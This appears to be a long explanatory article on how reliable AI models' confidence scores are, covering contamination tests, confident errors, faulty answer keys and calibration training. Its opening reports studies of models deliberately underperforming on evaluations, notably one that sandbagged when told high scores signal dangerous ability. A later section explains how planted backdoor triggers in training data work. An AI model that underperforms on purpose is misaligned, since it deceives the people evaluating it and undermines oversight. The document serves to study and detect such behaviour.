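Models sometimes underperform on purpose when they have a reason to. *Propensities Please* (2026) gave the model Kimi K2.6 a set of data-analysis questions. When a note explained that high scores would count as a sign of dangerous ability, the model deliberately underperformed on 43% of the questions. Without the note, it never did. After further training convinced the model that the evaluation was real and had consequences, it deliberately underperformed on 96% of the questions when given the note.

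Neuropsychologists test people who may be faking a memory or thinking problem by asking them questions with a fixed set of options, usually two. With two options, someone who knows nothing will get about half the questions right by guessing, so a person who scores far below half must know many of the answers and be avoiding them.

The binomial formula gives the probability of such a low score by chance. If there are n questions and a guess has a probability g of being right, then

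P(at most k right) = sum over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) × gⁱ × (1 − g)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Someone guessing on ten two-option questions has a 1.1% chance of getting at most one right. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns of guesses, of which one has no right answers and ten have exactly one, so the probability is 11/1,024. Low scores are harder to distinguish from guessing when questions have more options. With ten options, a guesser has a 12% chance of getting 20 out of 20 questions wrong, and it takes 44 questions to bring the chance of getting them all wrong below 1%.

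A score at or above chance doesn't show that someone is honest, because people can underperform without avoiding every right answer. Scores below chance are rare even among people who fake a problem.

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the method on three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. The prompt told them to underperform on purpose on 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. The lowest score among the 12 combinations of model and subject was 15.6%, above the 10% expected from guessing. The instruction had little effect on Qwen and Phi, which gave the same answer as before to between 61% and 89% of the questions.

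Qwen and Phi were able to avoid right answers, but being told to underperform didn't make them do so. When told instead to pick the option least likely to be right, they scored 3% or less in four of their eight combinations. The lowest score, 2.4%, is about 4 right answers out of 167. Guessing would produce a score that low only about once in 7,000 attempts.

Llama did follow the instruction to underperform, mostly by favouring certain answer positions. It chose option E for 32% of the questions and F for 26%. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) rotated the options so that each answer moved to a different letter. Llama chose E for 51% of the questions before the rotation and 50% after. With the rotated options, its accuracy was 72% when the right answer was at E and 4% when it was at A. Its overall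 accuracy without the instruction was 38%, so the instruction made it much more accurate on questions whose answer was E.

An unusual preference for certain letters could therefore be a warning sign, but the evidence is thin. Only one of the three models showed the strong effect, and its preference for E was much weaker in the first study than in the second, even though both used the same questions. The pattern was also less clear on individual questions, where Llama kept the same letter after the rotation only 37% of the time. Cacioli points out that the false-alarm rate is unknown, because other stressful prompts might produce the same preference.

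Neither study collected stated confidence or token probabilities. Stated confidence might have shown little, because models this small rarely state anything but high confidence. In the follow-up, Llama answered each question five times under the instruction to underperform, and its most common answer made up only 47% of the samples on average. But Cacioli didn't repeat the questions this way without the instruction, so it isn't clear that the instruction lowered consistency.

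A model that picks answer letters by position could have low confidence in its answers, but so could a model that doesn't know the correct ones. A single low confidence score is therefore almost no evidence of deliberate underperformance. Stronger evidence requires a pattern across many questions, such as accuracy below chance, a shift in the letters chosen, or an improbable mix of right and wrong answers that person-fit statistics can detect.

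### Four checks, in order

These checks start with the one that takes the least effort, and the result of each can change what the next one has to test. It helps to read the raw reply first to make sure the software recorded the right score.

1. **Reword the question.** Keep the meaning, state any hidden assumption, and use the model's usual language and format. If confidence returns to normal, the wording or format was probably responsible. If the answer changes as well, neither answer is safe without further checking.
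2. **Repeat it.** Ask the original and the reworded question several times, each in a new conversation, because Anthropic's routing fault tended to send follow-up messages to the same faulty server. If the model gives two sensible answers, suspect ambiguity. If the answers vary without any pattern, the model may not know. Agreement is only mild reassurance. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, 6 of the two models' 17 errors had the unanimous support of three further answers.
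3. **Compare with an earlier version.** Run the saved set of easy tasks and compare the scores with the old ones. Low scores across the set point to a change in the model or its software. On multiple-choice tests, compare how often the model picks each letter too. If only the one question is affected, give it to several other models. If most of them fail, it was never an easy task for models.
4. **Inspect the item.** Have someone who knows the subject work through the question without seeing the model's answer, looking for missing conditions, duplicate options, altered details and parts of an image that are hard to make out. They should then check the answer key, especially if several strong models agree on a different answer.

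## What can high confidence on a hard task signal?

Suppose a model rarely states 100% confidence on mathematics problems that most other models fail, but does so on a new one. It may be good at this kind of problem, or it may simply be wrong. It may have been trained on the question. If a test marks its answer wrong, the answer key may be wrong instead. Something in the prompt, such as a planted phrase or an unfamiliar format, may also have raised its confidence.

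High confidence on a hard task isn't unusual for many models. In the test on invented financial documents, GPT-5.6-sol gave every answer a confidence of at least 90% when it had only the relevant documents. Sánchez sorted the questions by how many linked look-ups they were designed to need. The model correctly answered all 24 questions with two look-ups, but only 14 of the 21 with five. Its scores of 90% or more therefore didn't distinguish the hard questions it got right from the seven it got wrong.

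How much a high score should raise anyone's expectations depends on how often the model is just as confident when it is wrong. Suppose a model solves 20% of the hard tasks of some kind. It states at least 95% confidence on 90% of the tasks it solves and on 60% of those it fails (all figures are invented). Then

P(right | confident) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.27

The high score raises the chance of a right answer just from 20% to 27%. If the model stated such high confidence on only 5% of the tasks it failed, the chance would be 82%.

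### A model that can do the task

A task that most models fail can be easy for a particular model. The LSAT puzzles were easy for the four strongest models, whose high confidence was justified. ChatGPT also solved a few of the open conjectures to which it had given confidence scores in the eighties.

This explanation often fails for small models. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) sorted small models' answers to hard multilingual exam questions by confidence. Even in the most confident fifth of answers, the error rate was 63% for Qwen3, 77% for Gemma 3 and 86% for Llama 3.2. The questions have up to ten options, so Llama's most confident answers were hardly better than guesses. Larger models from the same families corrected only 16% to 22% of these confident errors.

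If one model is more confident than another, that isn't good evidence that it's more capable either. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on the same graduate-level science questions. On average, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer in 89% of samples and mini in 82%, but GPT-4.1's most common answer was right slightly less often (48% against 52%).

New problems of the same kind are a better test. If a model solves nine out of ten such problems that most other models get wrong, its confidence on the original problem is probably justified. Some hard tasks have answers that are easy to check, for example by substituting a solution back into an equation, running a program against tests or putting a formal proof through a proof checker.

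### Errors without doubt

A model that has learned a falsehood will naturally be confident in it. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for a stranger case, in which a model confidently gives a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. They used trivia questions and open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters:

1. **Find questions the model knows.** They asked each question six times and kept those that the model consistently answered correctly.
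2. **Change the setting.** They put some harmless text before the question. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob take a test, and the text contains small deliberate mistakes.
3. **Measure certainty in the new errors.** They used the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy.
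4. **Choose a cutoff.** They took the value that best separated wrong answers from right ones in a sample with equal numbers of each.

Between 10% and 40% of the errors were on the "certain" side of the cutoff. Instruction tuning made the problem worse. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a token probability of 0.5 or more, while about a fifth of the tuned version's had 0.9 or more. Gemma 2 27B was at least as certain in its errors as the smaller 9B version.

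These errors also recur on the same questions more often than chance alone would explain. Simhi and colleagues found that, of the questions that produced confident errors from the tuned Mistral model in either setting, 36% did so in both. The share was 8% for errors picked at random.

The Alice and Bob setting has a weakness as a test of knowledge because a wrong answer could be a sensible prediction of what Bob would write. Bob answers the questions, and the text describes him as the weaker student, who only needs to pass. Confident errors also appeared in the child setting, which doesn't have this problem.

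In a follow-up, *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) checked whether the models really had the correct answers stored. They steered the models' activations towards correct answers, which should help only if the right answer is stored. Steering removed up to 22% of the errors on questions whose answers seemed to be stored, but less than 8% on the other questions. They also found that models with the same stored facts make errors on different questions, so a list of risky questions for one model won't transfer to another.

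Newer models also make errors despite having the relevant knowledge. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to distinguish between the members of a pair and recorded whether each model knew both, one or neither:

| Model | Wrong when it knew both | Wrong when it knew one | Share of all errors made when it knew both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 27.7% | 36% |
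| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6.0% | 27.1% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.3% | 36.7% | 53% |

The models were wrong much less often when they knew both members of a pair, but they knew both members of most pairs, so a third to a half of the errors still came from those pairs. The models usually stated lower confidence in their wrong answers than in their right ones, but in many settings their confidence in wrong answers was still high.

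Confidence can also be misleading on just the hardest part of a task. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) tested whether models understand what follows from sentences with words like "only" and "even". The models were generally less confident when they were wrong, but they made confident errors on sentences that presuppose something and on pairs of similar-looking sentences where one doesn't follow from the other.

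### Why asking again may not help

Ding measured how often repetition fails to expose a confident error. Each question went to an average of two or three participants, who each wrote their own prompt. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant given the question, meaning that at least 80% of the samples agreed but no more than 30% were right.

A second model may make the same mistake. Ding also ran three Claude models and found that the two smaller ones chose the same wrong answers as the GPT models more often than chance would predict. Faulty questions could explain some of these shared errors. Shuffling the options on multiple-choice questions helps, because part of the models' consistency came from a preference for certain positions.

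Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, tested whether small disturbances change a model's activations more when it is confidently wrong than when it is confidently right, as they should if confident errors are fragile. Okutomi found no clear difference in three open models. Some confident errors therefore seem to be as stable as correct knowledge, and slightly rewording the question may not reveal them.

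### An irrelevant passage in an economics exam

A model that misunderstands a hard problem can also mistake it for a routine one. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested how easily an irrelevant detail can cause this, using 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems with one verifiable answer each. Each problem had a second version with an extra passage, typically 37 words long, that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer.

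Thirty-eight models answered both versions five times each, with and without a request for an explanation, for a total of 45,402 graded responses. The passage reduced average accuracy from about 59% to 46%, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it.

In separate conversations, the models rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. The table groups the results by each model's own rating of the version without the passage:

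| Model's difficulty rating | Accuracy without the passage | Accuracy with it | Loss in points | Loss as a share of accuracy | Never solved without the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 (easiest) | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 26% | 14% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 21% | 13% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 17% | 20% |
| 7.6–9.5 (hardest) | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 16% | 42% |

Adding the passage reduced accuracy most on the problems that the models rated easiest. This is partly because a model that never solves a problem can't do worse with the passage, and such cases were three times as common in the hardest group as in the easiest. When Akimitsu excluded them, the link between rating and lost accuracy weakened and was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. A simple way to allow for these cases is to measure the loss as a share of accuracy, which they don't affect.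 That share still falls from 26% in the easiest group to 16% in the hardest.

The study is only indirect evidence about confidence, because the models rated difficulty, not the probability that their answers were right. Their difficulty ratings also correlated only weakly with their accuracy (−0.185). The models rated the versions with the passage as slightly easier, by 0.18 points, but that difference could be due to chance.

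The results are more useful for showing which checks fail. The models repeated their answers about as consistently with the passage as without it, and their answers followed from their written reasoning about as often (85% of the time with the passage, 86% without). So neither asking again nor checking that the answer follows from the reasoning would reveal most of these errors. Models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as the others. Deleting everything the problem doesn't need and asking again is a better check, but it requires someone who can tell what is irrelevant.

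### Questions the model has seen

If a model trained on a test question, it may confidently recall the answer to a problem it couldn't solve. PaCoST, the test that compares P(True) on original and reworded questions, looks for signs of this. If d is the original score minus the reworded score, s is the standard deviation of d, and n is the number of questions, the test computes

t = (mean of d) / (s / √n)

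If rewording made no difference, a t above about 1.65 would occur less than 5% of the time with many questions. But t also grows with the number of questions, so a large benchmark can give a significant result even when the average gap is tiny.

A recent use of the test shows the problem. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MMBench-Live*, made a new version of MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, and ran PaCoST on both versions with the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

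| Benchmark | Mean gap | Gap in standard deviations | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.0118 | 0.097 | 6.38 |
| MMBench-Live | 0.0060 | 0.059 | 4.54 |

Both results are highly significant, but Qwen2.5-VL can't have trained on the new questions, because it came out before GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the models that wrote them. One possible reason for the gap is that rewording makes questions slightly less natural. Liu and colleagues sensibly interpret only the difference between the two benchmarks. Their result also casts doubt on the signs of contamination that Zhang and colleagues, who introduced PaCoST, reported in almost every model and benchmark they tested.

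The MMBench figures also show why the test can't determine whether a model has seen a particular question. They imply a standard deviation of about 0.12, so a 12-point gap in either direction is ordinary for a single question, while the average gap is about one point.

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) introduced CoDeC, which measures the probability a model assigns to the text of a question, then measures it again with several other questions from the same dataset placed before it. If the dataset is new to the model, the probability should rise because the examples show the dataset's style and vocabulary. If the model has memorised the dataset, it learns little from the examples and they may disrupt its recall, so the probability can fall. The contamination score is the share of questions for which the probability falls.

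Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, ran CoDeC on two well-known mathematics sets, MATH and GSM8K. They also tested GSM8K+, their own variant, which keeps the word problems but gives new meanings to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so that a memorised answer is wrong:

| Model | MATH | GSM8K | GSM8K+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 14.9% | 1.3% | 0% |
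| Gemma 2 2B | 26.3% | 21.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 45.9% | 28.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.2% | 34.9% | 0% |
| Falcon3 3B | 70.8% | 78.1% | 0% |

Pythia's training text is older than both sets, so its score of 14.9% on MATH must be a false alarm. Other models' scores are therefore better compared with Pythia's than read as the share of questions a model has memorised. The zeros for GSM8K+ are also ambiguous, because examples that explain the new rules would raise the probability even if the model had memorised the original problems.

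### Why contamination is hard to detect in reasoning models

Later training can hide evidence that a model was trained on a benchmark's questions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on half of the questions from six benchmarks, with worked solutions from a stronger model. They then tested whether ten detection methods could tell that half from the other. A method based on average token probability had an AUROC of 0.75. That score fell to 0.61 after brief reinforcement learning on other questions, and approached 0.5, the level of chance, with more training.

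Training on the test questions still helped the model, which scored 5 points higher on average than a model that had the same training without them. Wang and colleagues traced most of the lost evidence to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how much a single update can change the model. When they removed clipping, the AUROC fell by 2 points instead of 14.

Detection was even harder when they trained finished reasoning models on the test questions as a last step. One model's average score rose from 48% to 60%, but almost all the methods did no better than chance. The training had also raised the model's confidence on similar questions it hadn't seen, so there was little difference to detect. PaCoST and CoDeC don't seem to have been among the ten methods, but PaCoST could have the same weakness, since its reworded copies are so similar to the original questions.

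Examining a model's internals hasn't provided a reliable way to tell whether it has seen a question before. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) trained probes to separate questions a model had seen from comparable ones it hadn't, and found no reliable difference even in models deliberately trained on test questions. One result looked significant at first (p = 0.0075), but p rose to 0.0745 after Braun allowed for uncertainty in a correction the method relies on. Braun also points out that some detectors seem to work only because the seen and unseen texts date from different periods, a difference a classifier can detect without using the model.

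The most direct way to check for memorisation on a single question is to change its numbers or conditions so that the right answer changes. A model that still gives the old answer just as confidently is probably recalling it. If it solves several altered versions, it can do this kind of problem, whether or not it saw the original. Failing the altered versions is weaker evidence of memorisation than repeating the old answer, because they can be harder than the original.

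### A wrong answer key

A confident answer that a test marks wrong may be right, because the test itself may contain errors. In *HLE-Verified*, Alibaba researchers and outside experts reviewed the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. They approved 668 without changes, corrected and approved 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain.

One question was about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes tokens and a target model accepts or rejects them. The task was to give the share of tokens that would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The answer in the original key was below 1, because of small numerical differences between computations on the hardware. In theory, the chance of accepting a token is the smaller of 1 and the ratio of the two models' probabilities for that token, so with identical models it is exactly 1. A model that confidently answered 1 would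 have been marked wrong.

The table shows results on text questions where the reviewers had changed the question or the answer:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% | 48.9% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 52.5% | 63% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 50.2% | 59% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.9% | 47.5% | 70% | 28% |

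After the corrections, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose by 30 points and its calibration error fell by 29, as we would expect if its confidence hardly changed and the corrections mainly turned answers marked wrong into answers marked right. But about half of its answers were still wrong, and a calibration error of 45% means it was still very overconfident. Faulty questions therefore explain only part of its apparent overconfidence.

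The corrected figures may be somewhat too favourable. Experts made the final decisions, but the reviewers used language models to propose corrections and check answers. Ding found that several models can share a mistake, and this could make a wrong correction look more convincing.

The paper's abstract reports a strong association between models' confidence and errors in either the question or the reference answer, but the supporting analysis covers only errors in the question. When the reviewers fixed those errors, average confidence rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points, depending on the model. This suggests that unusually low confidence can help find badly written questions. When several strong models confidently agree on an answer that differs from the reference answer, the reference answer may be wrong.

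### Planted triggers and unfamiliar inputs

High confidence can also come from a feature of the prompt unrelated to the task. Someone with access to a model's training data can plant a trigger by adding many examples in which a certain phrase is always followed by the same response. The training loss on these examples is lowest when the model gives each token of that response a probability of 1. The trigger therefore pushes those probabilities towards 1, however hard the question is.

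Researchers first studied such triggers in image classifiers. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a classifier that handled ordinary signs normally but read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if the stop sign had a small sticker on it. The best evidence that triggers affect confidence in language models is that ConfGuard detects planted responses by looking for long runs of tokens the model is almost certain of. A model can also be nearly certain of every token when it quotes a famous text or writes standard code, so such a run doesn't prove there is a trigger.

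An input that is very different from the training data can raise a classifier's confidence without anyone planning it. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune created images that looked like noise or abstract patterns to people, but that image classifiers assigned to familiar categories with more than 99% confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf explained in 2019 why this can happen in a common type of network. Far from the training data, the raw score of each category changes in a straight line with distance, so the gap between the top two scores usually keeps growing. With two categories, softmax turns a gap g into a probability of

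1 / (1 + exp(−g))

If the gap grows by 0.5 for each unit of distance, the probability is 73% at a distance of 2, 99.3% at 10 and 99.995% at 20. The classifier's confidence approaches 100% even though its training data contained nothing like the input.

This argument doesn't apply directly to language models, because most of them rescale their activations just before computing the raw scores, which prevents the scores from growing without limit. An unfamiliar input could still produce high confidence in other ways, but there is little evidence that it does. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* reports confident errors on multilingual exam questions, but unfamiliar languages alone can't explain them. On two other multilingual sets, one on reading comprehension and one on identifying topics, low confidence was a better guide to which errors a larger model could correct than it was on the exam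 questions. The difficulty of the exam questions probably matters more than the languages.

You can check for a trigger by removing or replacing, one at a time, the parts of the prompt that the task doesn't need. If changing a phrase changes both the answer and its confidence, you can then add the original phrase to unrelated prompts. A planted trigger should produce the same response there, whereas a misleading detail like those in the economics exam should matter only in its own problem. For an unfamiliar language or format, you can translate the question or rewrite it in a standard form and compare the results.

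### Which explanation fits

A sensible first step is to check whether the answer is right without relying on the answer key. If it is right, the model either can do the task or has seen the question, and the key is wrong if it gives a different answer. If it is wrong, the model may have made an ordinary confident error, recalled a wrong answer from its training data, or reacted to something in the prompt. More than one explanation can apply, since a model may have memorised an incorrect answer key.

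| Explanation | Accompanying evidence | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do the task | It does well on similar problems that other models fail | Verify the answer independently and try fresh problems of the same kind |
| It is wrong and sure | The answer stays the same when repeated, and the explanation may look sound | Verify the answer independently, then remove irrelevant details to look for the cause |
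| It has seen the question | Confidence is higher on original questions than on reworded ones across the dataset | Change the question so that the right answer changes, and see whether the model gives the old one |
| The answer key is wrong | Several strong models confidently give the same answer, which differs from the key | Have an expert solve the question without seeing the key or the models' answers |
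| A planted trigger raises the score | Long runs of tokens have probabilities close to 1, even though the text isn't a quotation or standard code | Remove the suspected phrase, then try it in unrelated prompts |
| An unfamiliar input raises the score | The language, format or subject is far from what the model usually handles well | Put the same question in a familiar form and compare both the answer and the confidence |

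## Can training make confidence scores reliable?

Simple prompt changes can reduce overconfidence, such as showing a model its own answer as if the user had written it, or asking for confidence without an answer. Developers with access to a model's probabilities or weights can also rescale the scores afterwards, reward accurate confidence during training, or change the model's activations while it states a figure. These methods can greatly reduce average calibration error, but they help much less with the errors that a model makes every time.

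### Temperature scaling

The cheapest correction is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made popular. It uses the same temperature setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, but developers fit the value to data:

1. Collect questions with known answers that played no part in training the model.
2. Find the temperature T that minimises the average of −ln p, where p is the probability of the right option.
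3. Divide the raw scores by T for every later question.

With two options, a probability p becomes

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that this version, which needs only the probabilities, gives the same result as dividing the raw scores. For a realistic value of T, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) fitted a temperature of 3.3 to Gemma 3 12B on two-option questions about latitude. At that temperature, probabilities change as follows:

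| Before | After |
|---|---|
| 99% | 80% |
| 95% | 71% |
| 80% | 60% |
| 60% | 53% |

Temperature scaling doesn't change which option a model prefers, so accuracy stays the same. With two options, the answers also keep their order from most to least confident, so AUROC doesn't change either. With more options, the order can shift a little. *Safety-Flag* (2026) applied temperature scaling to language models that decide whether content breaks a platform's rules. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and at 9.0 a probability of 99% drops to 62%. The correction cut the models' ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but a human reviewer who checked the least confident decisions would still have received the same ones.

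Temperature scaling works better on token probabilities than on stated confidence. Many models often state 100% confidence, and the formula leaves 100% unchanged at any temperature.

### Why one temperature isn't enough

Mattei and Loureiro prove that raising the temperature makes a classifier less certain about every input, except where all the options are already tied. A temperature above 1 therefore lowers confidence on all other inputs, and a temperature below 1 raises it. A single temperature can't correct the hard-easy effect that Michael and colleagues measured in LifeEval, because that requires lowering confidence on hard questions and raising it on easy ones.

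Suppose a model gives 90% confidence on every two-option question. Half the questions are easy, and it gets 97% of them right. The other half are hard, and it gets 60% right (all figures are invented). Its overall accuracy is 78.5%, so the best single temperature is 1.70, which turns 90% into 78.5%:

| Questions | Accuracy | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97% | −7 points | −18.5 points |
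| Hard | 60% | +30 points | +18.5 points |
| Together | 78.5% | +11.5 points | 0 |

The ECE across all questions is now zero, but the scores are worse than before on easy questions and still far too high on hard ones.

A milder version of this happened in *Chinese Decision* (2026), which trained small models to choose among listed options in Chinese. For the smallest model, one temperature of 1.11 had these effects on ECE:

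| Questions | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| General | 3.03% | 1.69% |
| Medical | 0.17% | 1.13% |
| Legal | 5.70% | 4.03% |
| Financial | 1.50% | 3.06% |
| All together | 1.07% | 0.28% |

The combined figure of 0.28% is lower than that for any single subject because opposite errors cancel out. After the correction, the model was still overconfident on general questions but had become underconfident on medical and financial ones. These errors are small. Temperature scaling lowered the combined ECE of all six models in the study, but it improved calibration on every subject for only one of them.

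One remedy is to fit a separate temperature for each subject or difficulty level, but this works only if the developer knows which group a new question belongs to. Another is to use a formula with both a slope and an intercept, which can lower low scores and raise high ones. But no formula that uses only the score can separate an easy question from a hard one if the model gives both the same score. With the quiz prompt, for example, GPT-4o's average confidence was the same on NQ-open and the much harder SimpleQA. Fixing that requires the model to give easy and hard questions different scores.

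### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reasoning models usually learn through reinforcement learning that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it rewards guessing just as most tests do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence after each answer and subtracted the squared error of that figure from the reward. If p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

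reward = y − (p − y)²

A right answer earns 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.75 at 50%. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.25 at 50%.

To see what this encourages, let q be the true chance that the answer is right. The expected squared error is the same as for the Brier score, (p − q)² + q(1 − q), so the expected reward is

q − (p − q)² − q(1 − q) = q² − (p − q)²

The last term is zero only when p equals q, so the model does best by stating the true probability. The reward is then q², which grows with q, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

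Both parts of the reward are necessary. If training rewarded only a small squared error, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. The choice of penalty matters too. If the reward used the logarithm of the stated probability instead of the squared error, a model that correctly stated a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn 0.

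Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two passages. They removed one or both of the passages from two thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the information it needed. They also trained separate copies on mathematics, and tested every copy on other kinds of question:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, calibration reward | ECE, ordinary reward | ECE, calibration reward |
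|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | five other sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The calibration reward reduced accuracy little or not at all, and calibration improved even on unfamiliar questions. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that an ECE of 0.21 or 0.25 is still high, and that the trained model may give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

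The fall in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 also makes the scores look more informative than they are. With the ordinary reward, the ECE on HotpotQA equalled the share of wrong answers, as it would if the model had stated about 100% every time. Much of the improvement could therefore come from lower confidence on every answer. The trained model's Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.235 for a constant forecast of 62.1%. Its scores did become better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.50 to 0.69.

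The trained model also wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence score, but most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers told the model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding an analysis to the model trained with the ordinary reward reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Limits of calibration rewards

The derivation shows which behaviour earns the highest reward, but training may not produce that behaviour. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that the goals of accuracy and calibration conflict during training. They show that in an overconfident model, changes that make right answers more likely tend to raise confidence too. They do not account for the fact that higher accuracy would itself narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy. To avoid the conflict,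 they apply the reward for correctness only to the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and the reward for calibration only to the tokens of the confidence figure.

On five mathematics benchmarks, this method reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128. Accuracy matched that of ordinary training and was 4.3% higher than with the method of Damani and colleagues, but that accuracy advantage may not hold generally. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on eight mathematics benchmarks and found accuracies of 64.7% with the separated rewards, 65.3% with the combined reward and 64.2% with ordinary training.

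Wang and colleagues identify a more basic obstacle. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model already does at least occasionally, and models rarely state low confidence. Before this training, three open models gave a figure below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics questions. If a model states a certain value with probability π, the push that training gives to that value is

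π × (expected reward for that value − average expected reward)

Suppose the model should state 30% confidence on some question, but it states 95% 99 times out of 100 and 30% only once. Training then pushes it towards 30% about 25 times more weakly than if it stated each figure half the time.

Qwen3-8B still showed a hard-easy effect after training with the combined reward. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics set than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

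To fix this, Wang and colleagues add a stage of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%, so the average target is still 60%. They train on equal numbers of examples for every target value so the model learns to use the whole scale. The model learns to copy the reasoning only from right answers.

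This stage improved average calibration and discrimination for all five reward methods tested. With the combined reward, ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight sets of general questions. AUROC on the general questions rose only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.71. As in the study by Damani and colleagues, the scores were much less reliable on questions unlike those in training.

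### Steering stated confidence

Another approach assumes that a model's activations already contain a good estimate of its accuracy, but that its stated confidence doesn't reflect this estimate. Miao and Ungar (2026) tested this in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, using open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. For Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with measured accuracy.

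Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. The cosine of the angle between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are perpendicular. Two perpendicular probes can still give related predictions, so the researchers also compared groups of ten directions for each quantity. These groups were nearly as far apart as groups chosen at random.

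They then used the first probe to correct the stated figure:

1. The probe reads the activations for a question and estimates the model's chance of answering correctly.
2. The software looks up how strongly it must steer the model to make it state that figure on average. Steering adds a fixed pattern to the activations, taken from the difference between cases of high and low stated confidence.
3. The model states its confidence under steering, and solves the problem in a separate run.

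The separate run matters because steering made answers worse when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply. The table shows the ECE on mathematics problems:

| Model | Stated confidence | With steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 times |

The paper describes the reduction as 4 to 7 times, although its figures give a wider range. The method can make stated confidence follow an internal estimate, but all the information about accuracy comes from the probe. A developer who has built the probe could use its output directly, and the study doesn't test whether steering improves on that. The probe's mistakes will also carry over to the steered score. The steering pattern from mathematics also moved confidence up and down on three other kinds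 of question, but the calibration results cover only mathematics.

### Teaching a model its own record

Asking a question ten times takes more compute than asking once, so it would be useful to train a model to state in one reply the confidence that ten replies would have shown. Cacioli tried this with Gemma 3 4B in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. Cacioli preregistered the experiment, publishing the plan and the criteria for success before collecting the results.

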